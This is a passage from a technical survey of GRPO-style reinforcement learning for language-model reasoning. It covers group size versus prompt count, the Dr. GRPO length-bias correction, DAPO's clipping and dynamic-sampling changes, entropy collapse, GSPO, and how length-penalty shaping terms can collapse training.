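Other remedies change how many answers each prompt gets. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that samples eight trial answers per prompt, then distributes the rest of the budget, an average of 24 more, to prompts likely to produce a mixed group. The trial answers must be a small part of the total, or too few remain to redistribute. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that relies on past results instead and samples fewer answers for prompts that have repeatedly produced silent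 groups.

Other methods look for a new difference between answers with equal rewards. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes an earlier method that bases advantages in silent groups on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was at each token. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, adds a score for the quality of each attempt, so that a clean success can rank above a clumsy one. With 512 attempts per update, the score helped most in groups of eight, less in groups of 16 and hardly at all in groups of 32. Larger groups are less often silent, so such methods have fewer groups to work on.

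### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A training budget of 1,024 answers could cover 128 prompts with eight answers each or 64 prompts with 16. If a good baseline is already available, theory favours using as many prompts as possible. Suppose an update uses B answers, with m for each prompt. Its variance is

(m · V_between + V_within) / B

where V_between measures how much the average update differs from prompt to prompt, and V_within how much it varies between answers to the same prompt. The variance is lowest at m = 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) makes this argument and tests it by comparing one answer per prompt with eight. Both versions used baselines calculated from eight other answers, generated in advance. GRPO itself needs m to be at least 2.

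The choice also depends on how much compute each answer takes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion when every answer takes the same amount. It adds that further answers to a prompt can take less compute than the first, because the model has to process the prompt only once, which favours larger groups when prompts are long.

Experiments can mislead if they change the batch size but not the learning rate. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that earlier comparisons of prompt-selection methods fixed both the number of prompts per step and the learning rate, and that changing either can alter which method looks best.

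Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. With either 1,024 or 2,048 answers per update, training progressed about equally fast with groups of eight and groups of 16, although the larger groups covered half as many prompts. In a separate test, doubling the batch without adjusting the learning rate increased the number of answers needed to reach the same accuracy by 67%.

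This result covers only answers used for training. Li and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved, favoured those with success rates near 50%, and discarded any remaining groups whose answers all received the same reward. Larger groups could still be better on unfiltered problems because they would waste fewer answers.

Larger batches also helped only up to a point. With groups of eight, batches of 512 to 8,192 answers per update had similar learning curves for the same total number of answers. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 cut the time to reach 77% accuracy on AIME problems from 11.9 hours to 8.4, because the hardware generated answers more efficiently. Batches of 16,384 or more needed about 60% more answers and took longer than batches of 1,024.

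In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of dividing a sampling budget among prompts per update, answers per prompt and number of updates. They counted every generated answer, including those in silent groups. The best group size grew with the total budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, groups of up to 512 helped at the largest budgets, but groups of 2,048 brought no further gain. The number of prompts per update mattered much less on these problems. When the size of each update was fixed, short runs did better with more prompts and long runs with more answers per prompt.

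Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, but this explains only part of their benefit. PPO showed the same trend, although it does not depend on such mixed groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to reduced interference, which occurs when learning one problem makes the policy worse at another. At equal compute, groups of eight left some initially solvable problems unsolved, while groups of 128 produced more even progress across problems.

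Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size was smaller on hard problems, which the model initially solved at most 6.25% of the time. Hard problems need more answers in Bay and Yearick's table, but the table applies to one problem at a time, while Cheng and colleagues had to divide a budget among many. Very large groups used much of that budget on problems that the model still could not solve, and smaller groups allowed more updates on problems where it was making progress.

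The best group size also depends on the goal. On hard problems, getting at least one right answer in four attempts required larger groups than getting all four right. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that accuracy usually rose and then fell as groups grew within a fixed budget. On MATH, the best size was usually 64, but it was 128 at larger budgets.

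## Why wrong answers grew longer, and the Dr. GRPO correction

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that answer. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division makes wrong answers grow longer. R1-Zero's answers had lengthened throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, for instance by checking its own work. Liu and colleagues proposed that the formula might cause part of the growth.

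### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

In a group of eight with two right answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and each right one +1.73. After the division by length, each token gets the following weight:

| | Answer of 100 tokens | Answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (−0.58) | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |
| Right answer (+1.73) | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |

The long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token. Having ten times as many tokens does not make up for this, because the ordinary policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the sum of the token log-probabilities, without dividing by their number. Compared with that, GRPO trains the policy as if the short wrong answer had an advantage of −0.0058 and the long one only −0.00058. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

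A weak penalty can even make an answer more likely. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt and a separate adjustable score for each. The right answer has 300 tokens and a probability of 25%. Two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, have a probability of 37.5% each. Without the division by length, a small update lowers the probability of both wrong answers by the same amount. With it, only the short wrong answer loses probability, and about a fifth of that loss goes to the long wrong answer, because the long answer's penalty of −0.00058 is milder than the average of −0.00094 across all three.

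The effect on overall length depends on the policy's accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that high accuracy pushes answers to get shorter and low accuracy pushes them to get longer. It argues that the two effects largely balance in GRPO but matter more in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole answer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the role of wrong answers with a simpler fine-tuning method and found that training on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

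Group comparison does not cause this bias. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by answer length, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss.

### The correction

Liu and colleagues named their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes both divisions:

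J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/M) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) ], with Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

M is a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in an answer. With M = 3,000, every token of a wrong answer in the group of eight gets −0.25/3,000, or about −0.00008, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Removing the standard deviation also stops GRPO from giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

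The formula has no KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues considered unnecessary when a verifier supplies the reward.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on questions from MATH, with a verifier checking the final result. Under both versions, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO.

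On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was similar. Liu and colleagues show the lengths only as curves. They repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and again found that Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

The difference may take time to appear. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 GSM8K questions before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. The increase fits the length bias, but with so few wrong answers, 14 tokens could easily be chance.

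Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train several larger or more specialised models. These are average scores on the five tests, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens:

| Starting model | Before | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with extra training on mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
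| The same, with further training on questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 processors, the best result at the time for a model of its size trained this way. But much of the gain did not require reinforcement learning. The "before" scores for the Qwen models were measured with a fixed prompt template. Without the template, the models scored 33.1% and 38.2% before reinforcement learning, so removing it accounts for about half of the improvement. The table also has no GRPO runs from the same starting models, so readers cannot tell from it how much the correction added.

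### Whether longer answers mean deeper reasoning

The length bias does not fully explain why R1-Zero's answers grew. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero and its base model on 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of their answers in characters:

| | Base model | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0× |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9× |

Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold. If the length bias were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones. R1-Zero solved harder questions than the base model could, and these probably need longer answers, which would raise the average length of right answers. Difficulty may also explain why wrong answers are longer than right ones in both models, since wrong answers come more often from hard questions.

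*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers also grew longer on questions the model always got right, where extra length serves no purpose. Groups for these questions provide no training signal, so the growth must come from training on other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions had the same effect, which again suggests that GRPO's formula is not the only cause.

Signs of reflection are not reliable evidence of better reasoning either. The base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often. For each question on which it had reflected, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

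*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate at every level of difficulty. But a bad opening may cause both the length and the wrong result, in which case cutting the answer short would not fix it. When the model continued from the first 20% of a wrong answer, its accuracy was already well below that of a fresh start.

Other evidence shows that hard problems do need long answers. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's long answers. Raising its token limit from 3,000 to 8,000 increased its score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 33.3%, and its average over the five tests from 28.5% to 54.7%. Some of this improvement came from fewer answers being cut off before reaching a result. Even so, the model could use the extra tokens to solve problems it otherwise failed.

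To find the best answer length, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of different strengths and with no penalty in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when trained without a penalty, with answers averaging over 12,000 tokens.

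The most common result among several answers kept getting more accurate as answers grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Longer reasoning made the correct result the most common one on more problems, but it also made more of the individual answers differ from the most common one. A user who takes a majority vote may therefore benefit from longer answers than a user who samples only one.

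The benefit of longer answers also depends on how hard the problem is. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. Length mattered mainly on questions with success rates between 25% and 75%, where accuracy was highest near the average length of right answers. Longer answers hardly helped on harder questions. Rewarding length directly made answers longer, but late in training the extra text increasingly repeated the same steps.

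Some tasks need little reasoning. In *LORE* (2025), a model that judges how well products match a search gave shorter answers as reinforcement learning improved it. So length is a poor measure of progress unless accuracy on problems of known difficulty rises with it.

### Later tests of the correction

Dividing by length has the advantage of reducing the extra noise from long answers. If a group has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both are divided by the same constant, the long answer supplies most of the noise. By a formula in *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), dividing by the constant gives this group about 1.7 times as much noise, relative to the size of the update, as dividing each answer by its own length. Shen and colleagues likewise describe Dr. GRPO as accepting more noise in return for less bias.

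He, Luo and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| Constant in place of length | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Full Dr. GRPO | 75.5% | 80.9% | 50.6% | 57.9% |

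The correction made almost no difference in mathematics and lowered scores on the CountDown puzzle. Answers to the puzzle often ran past the length limit, and these very long answers dominated the update when their contribution was not scaled down.

*VL Norm* proposes a compromise that still gives long answers less weight but keeps the total weight of each group constant. This version had the best average score, 69.1% against GRPO's 68.0%. The researchers call it unbiased, but their proof assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to whether it is right. Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to that relation, so the compromise would still favour long wrong answers over short ones.

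Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested parts of the correction at larger scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they got similar results whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither. The method of averaging over tokens made more difference. They projected that, with very long training, averaging within each answer, as GRPO does, would give a lower final score than pooling the tokens of all answers to a prompt, as DAPO does. They did not test Dr. GRPO's constant.

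Pooling tokens also removes the advantage of long wrong answers over short ones, but it does not always give better results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques, found that pooling helped an 8-billion-parameter base model, but GRPO's averaging did better on most datasets when they started from a version already trained to follow instructions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% on an agent task with GRPO's averaging and 12.2% with pooled tokens. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the better method depended on the learning rate.

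### The October 2026 comparison

Hou tested these choices at small scale in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (October 2026). Hou trained OLMo-2, an open base model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K for 80 steps, using 32 questions and eight answers to each per step. All four variants replaced the division by length with a constant. The first changed nothing else, and the second was the full Dr. GRPO. The third also dropped both the standard deviation and the group average, and the fourth divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Hou ran each variant twice, with different random seeds.

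Standard GRPO scored 52.6% on 1,024 held-out questions. The two Dr. GRPO runs scored 52.9% and 54.4%, leads of 3 and 18 questions. Runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so these leads could be due to chance. Hou concludes that the differences among all the variants are within seed noise, but their averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, more than twice the largest gap between seeds. Some of the variants may really differ, but two runs of each are too few to tell.

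The prompt mattered far more than the formula. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%. Without them, more than 99% of groups would have provided no training signal at the start.

Hou's experiment gave a length bias little opportunity to develop. The standard run's answers averaged about 107 tokens at the start and 126 to 136 after 200 steps, with a limit of 512. R1-Zero was trained for many more steps and wrote far longer answers, so a small preference for long wrong answers had far more time to build up. Hou does not report separate lengths for right and wrong answers.

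Liu, Chen and colleagues claimed that Dr. GRPO would save tokens while keeping accuracy about the same, so similar accuracy does not count against it. Given Hou's results, the method is unlikely to change accuracy much early in training, at least for a small model solving school arithmetic. Testing the claim about length would require longer runs on harder problems, with several seeds and separate length measurements for right and wrong answers.

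## How DAPO kept answers varied during training

In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting point. The team traced the gap to several faults in the training and changed GRPO to correct them. Their version, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO), scored 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It keeps GRPO's advantage formula and gets its reward from a program that checks the final result.

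### Entropy collapse

The first fault was *entropy collapse*. The entropy of a policy's choice of token is

H = −Σ π log π

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and odds of 99 to 1 give 0.06. In the DAPO team's first runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

Group comparison can cause this even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, point out that equally rewarded answers get equal advantages, so the total credit for a method of solution depends on how often the policy already uses it. Suppose that a policy solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score, the average update changes the policy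 as follows:

| | At the start | When 90% of answers are right | When 99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (right) | 60% | 82% | 96% |
| Method B (right) | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Method B always gives the right result, but it loses probability because method A appears six times as often and receives six times the credit. Later groups contain mostly method A, and in more of them every answer gets the same reward, which leaves fewer groups with differences to learn from.

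*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, gives an approximate rule for the change in entropy after one update:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

Here η is the step size and Cov is the covariance between a choice's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when the policy's most likely choices also receive the highest rewards, which is common once a model is fairly good at a task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested a version of the rule on 11 training runs. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 42 of 44 intervals between saved models.

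The rule leaves out clipping and predicts no change in entropy when rewards are random. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, saw entropy fall in runs with random rewards and traced the fall to clipping. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other proposed causes of falling entropy, including the reuse of old samples and early overconfidence at a few important decision points.

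### A higher upper clipping limit

Clipping had no effect in DeepSeekMath, which updated the policy once per round of sampling. DAPO sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates before sampling again. During these updates, the policy moved away from the one that had generated the answers, and many probability ratios reached the limit of 1 + ε.

That limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. The next table shows how far the probability of a token with a positive advantage can rise before the token stops contributing to the updates on that batch.

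| Probability when sampled | Limit with ε = 0.2 | Limit with ε = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.28% |
| 90% | 108%, so no real limit | 115%, so no real limit |

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the clipping limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 99.9% without reaching its limit. Even if the rare token reached its limit in every round of sampling, it would need 22 rounds to get from 1% to 50%, or 16 rounds with ε = 0.28. Updates from other tokens can still push a clipped token's probability past the limit.

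The tokens that reached the upper limit in the team's runs had an average probability below 20%. DAPO therefore raises the upper ε to 0.28, a change the team calls Clip-Higher. It keeps the lower ε at 0.2 because a wider lower range would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it.

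DeepSeek used an ε of 10 for R1, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% in one round. Clipping therefore hardly limited unlikely tokens in R1's training.

### Replacing silent groups

As the policy improved, more groups contained only correct answers. These groups contributed no gradient because their advantages were all zero, so each update relied on fewer prompts and became noisier. DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, then draws new prompts until the batch holds 512 groups with both right and wrong answers. Unlike Clip-Higher, it does not make the policy's answers more varied.

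The extra sampling added little time in the team's set-up because each step already had to wait for the longest answers, and training reached the same score sooner. In the open-source library verl, the DAPO settings generate answers to 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. The filter depends only on whether answers are correct, not on any length penalty, which matters when the reward has several parts.

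Dynamic sampling does not always help. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the CountDown number puzzle and got the best results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. With it on, each step took more than 25% longer, and accuracy stopped improving after about step 75. Lian suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones to compare. But DAPO as published keeps or discards whole groups, so this would not happen, and the cause remains unclear.

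### Long and cut-off answers

DAPO reports that very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words. GRPO divides by answer length, so it penalised these patterns too weakly to stop them, and both length and entropy rose to unhealthy levels. High entropy can therefore also be a problem, when the added variety is nonsense.

DAPO pools the tokens of all the answers in a group and gives each token the same weight. If a group has a right answer of 1,000 tokens and a rambling wrong one of 9,000, every token gets a weight of 1/10,000. Unlike the published formula, verl's code pools tokens across many groups, so prompts with long answers count for more.

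Answers that ran past the length limit caused a different problem. Training cut them off and scored them as failures, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The team first tried leaving cut-off answers out of the update, which made training much more stable. It then introduced a gradual penalty, added to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total reward if right |
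|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20,480 (the limit) | −1 | 0 |

The policy thus gets a warning before it reaches the limit, and a slightly overlong right answer still earns more than a wrong one.

### Why DAPO has no KL penalty

In training chat assistants, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already writes well. A base model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so the DAPO team considered the penalty unnecessary and removed it. Training then no longer needs the reference model, which would take about 64 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each.

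A small KL penalty may still help in other settings. In Lian's GRPO runs, accuracy was best with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01. Lower values brought no improvement, and 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, did considerably worse. DAPO without a KL penalty performed badly with groups of two, whose advantages are very noisy.

### What each change added

The DAPO team added the changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

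| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36% | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% | +2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | +3 |
| + averaging over pooled tokens | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | +8 |

Each gain depends on which changes came before it. Dynamic sampling added 8 points to a version that already had the other changes, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. When two changes address the same fault, the one added first gets most of the credit. Leaving out cut-off answers and penalising long ones overlap like this, and according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the best DAPO run did not leave out cut-off answers. The 6-point gain in the second row therefore does not measure a part of the final method.

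Adding a single change to plain GRPO would show what that change does alone. Removing it from the finished method, as ByteDance later did with VAPO, shows whether the other changes can make up for its absence.

Chance also affects the gains, because another training run could end with a different score. verl's reruns, made with the public code, divide the credit quite differently:

| Version | DAPO paper | verl's rerun |
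|---|---|---|
| Without pooled tokens or dynamic sampling | 41% | 44% |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42% | 50% |
| Full DAPO | 50% | 52% |

Pooling tokens added 1 point in the paper and 6 in the reruns, while dynamic sampling added 8 points in the paper and 2 in the reruns. Together they added 9 points in the paper and 8 in the reruns, so the combined gain is much better established than either part. The comparison is not exact, because the 50% result came from an internal version of the code, according to the project's code page, ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR's *DAPO* (2025). The 44% rerun also used different processors and older software than the other two reruns.

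The 3-point lead over DeepSeek's model is weaker evidence for the method than the 20-point gain over plain GRPO, because DAPO and DeepSeek used different training data. The DAPO team collected 17,000 problems and rewrote them so that every answer was a whole number, which makes checking more reliable. For instance, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks, in effect, for 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

### Whether preserving entropy improves results

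DAPO found that a slow rise in entropy was associated with better performance. But raising the clipping limit, the change aimed most directly at entropy, added only 2 points in the table.

Cui and colleagues studied entropy in 11 models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Test performance R followed the curve

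R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. Once entropy reaches zero, the score is b − a and the curve allows no further gain. This suggests that a policy which uses up its entropy early also stops improving early. However, scores on this curve rise as entropy falls, so it does not show that slowing the fall would help.

Experiments that deliberately change entropy provide better evidence. Cui and colleagues restricted updates for the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Their Clip-Cov method drops these tokens from the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe* for these methods, both beat GRPO, by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and Liu (2026)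 varied the clipping limits during training and also reported better scores. One of their schedules raised entropy first and lowered it later.

When Lian added an entropy bonus to PPO, however, accuracy was lower throughout a 520-step run. Chen, Li and colleagues cite studies in which training a model directly to reduce its entropy improved its reasoning. In their own experiments, reducing entropy was not enough to improve performance, and they concluded that entropy did not cause the gains they saw with random rewards.

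Yu, Li and Wu made the broadest comparison, training two Qwen2.5 models with six methods on the same 8,000 problems. The next table shows some of their results on 500 MATH problems. It also gives pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right.

| Method | 3B, one answer | 3B, pass@64 | 7B, one answer | 7B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
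| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO, another variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training. Its accuracy with one answer was only 2.8 points below GRPO's on the smaller model and 0.8 points below on the larger, but its pass@64 was clearly the lowest. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training on the smaller model but did not beat GRPO's accuracy with one answer. Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy on that model but had the best average over five tests.

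One reason for the mixed results is that entropy measures several kinds of variety at once. In the example with methods A and B, much of the early fall in entropy comes from removing wrong answers, which is the purpose of training. Yu, Li and Wu found that wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones in all 12 trained models they compared. Keeping entropy high can therefore preserve a variety of wrong answers as well as right ones.

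Low entropy thus did little harm to ordinary accuracy in these runs. However, the runs used one random seed and covered each problem only once, so they cannot show whether a more varied policy would have kept improving for longer, which was the DAPO team's concern. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov produced larger gains at 32 billion parameters, so preserving entropy may matter more for larger models.

Raising entropy also has risks. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In two later versions, entropy rose out of control, and a higher clipping limit alone did not solve the problem.

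### Instability and GSPO

In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that GRPO training of very large models sometimes collapsed beyond recovery. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this to using a separate probability ratio for each token, which adds noise that builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios and clips whole answers. It trained more efficiently than GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. About 10% of the parts in use changed after each update, which made single-token ratios erratic. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that a close variant of GSPO learned about equally well without weighting updates by the ratio, as long as it kept the clipping, so the benefit probably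 comes from clipping whole answers.

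## How length and format terms can take over training

Developers often add a *shaping term*, a reward or penalty for something other than correctness, such as R1's format reward or DAPO's penalty for very long answers. GRPO can turn this term into the main training signal. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in the shaping term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes even tiny differences count as much as differences in correctness. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small model with a mild length penalty. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 71.5% to 8.0%, and its answers shrank to a few tokens.

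### Why a smaller penalty has the same effect

The reward in these experiments was

r = c − λ · min(length / 512, 1)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is in characters, and the coefficient λ, usually 0.3, sets the size of the penalty. The penalty looks harmless, because even the longest right answer scores 0.7 and no wrong answer scores above 0.

Suppose that five answers to a prompt are all wrong. Without the penalty, the group would be silent. With it, the rewards differ:

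| Length in characters | Reward, λ = 0.3 | Reward, λ = 0.15 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −0.05 | −0.025 | +1.40 |
| 171 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.86 |
| 341 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 427 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.75 |
| 512 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −1.29 |

Halving λ halves each reward's distance from the mean, but it also halves the standard deviation, from 0.093 to 0.046. If ℓᵢ is the length of answer i divided by 512, and ℓ̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these lengths, the advantage is

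Aᵢ = (−λℓᵢ + λℓ̄) / (λσ) = (ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ) / σ

and λ cancels. Yu calls these *phantom advantages*. They teach the policy to give up quickly, and they are nearly as large as the +1.73 that each right answer gets in a group with two right answers out of eight.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, correctness still matters more than length. If the 512-character answer were right, it would score 0.70 and get an advantage of +1.96, while the 85-character answer would get −0.20. Halving the coefficient λ would cut the gap between the shortest and longest wrong answers from 0.58 to 0.27.

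A verifier that awards only 1 or 0 limits the magnification. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is then between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies reward differences by two to three. The factor is almost 11 for the five wrong answers above, and it can be far larger for smaller differences. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this contrast for a system that recommends films. If the reward for a film is the share of people who suggested it, a film that one person in 40 suggested can get the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested. One run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the magnification as a worst case because a run with a different model and a control on list length trained normally.

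### How the choice of filter decided the outcome

Yu based the penalty on a real failure, in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to 7 under a hand-tuned reward. To study it under controlled conditions, Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 32 prompts per step and five answers to each. Three versions of the training differed only in which groups they excluded from the update:

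1. The first excluded no groups.
2. The second excluded groups whose answers all had the same total reward, including the length penalty.
3. The third excluded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong.

The table gives accuracy after 40 steps for this model and for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The models started at about 71.5% on GSM8K and 52% on MATH.

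| Groups excluded | GSM8K, 1.5B, with division | GSM8K, 1.5B, no division | MATH, 7B, with division | MATH, 7B, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Same total reward | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Same correctness | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The first column averages four runs for each version. One of the four unfiltered runs kept an accuracy of 24.7%, and the other three ended below 5%. Every other figure comes from a single run, but the collapse recurred with both models and both sets of problems, including the small model on MATH.

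Filtering by total reward failed because wrong answers of different lengths have different totals. Before the policy collapsed, this filter excluded only about 2 of the 32 groups in each step, whereas the correctness filter excluded 16 to 24. Once the policy had collapsed and gave identical answers, the total-reward filter excluded all 32 groups, but by then it was too late to help.

Reducing λ to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy fell to 5.5% without a filter and 3.3% with the total-reward filter. Larger penalties sped up the collapse, as expected if λ still matters in mixed groups. With λ at 0.5 and no filter, answers averaged one token and none were correct.

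Yu attributes the damage to groups in which every answer was wrong. But the correctness filter also excludes groups in which every answer was right, and in those the length penalty favours the shortest answer at full strength. Because starting accuracy was above 70%, many of the excluded groups must have contained only right answers. Some of the damage may therefore have begun with right answers that became too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

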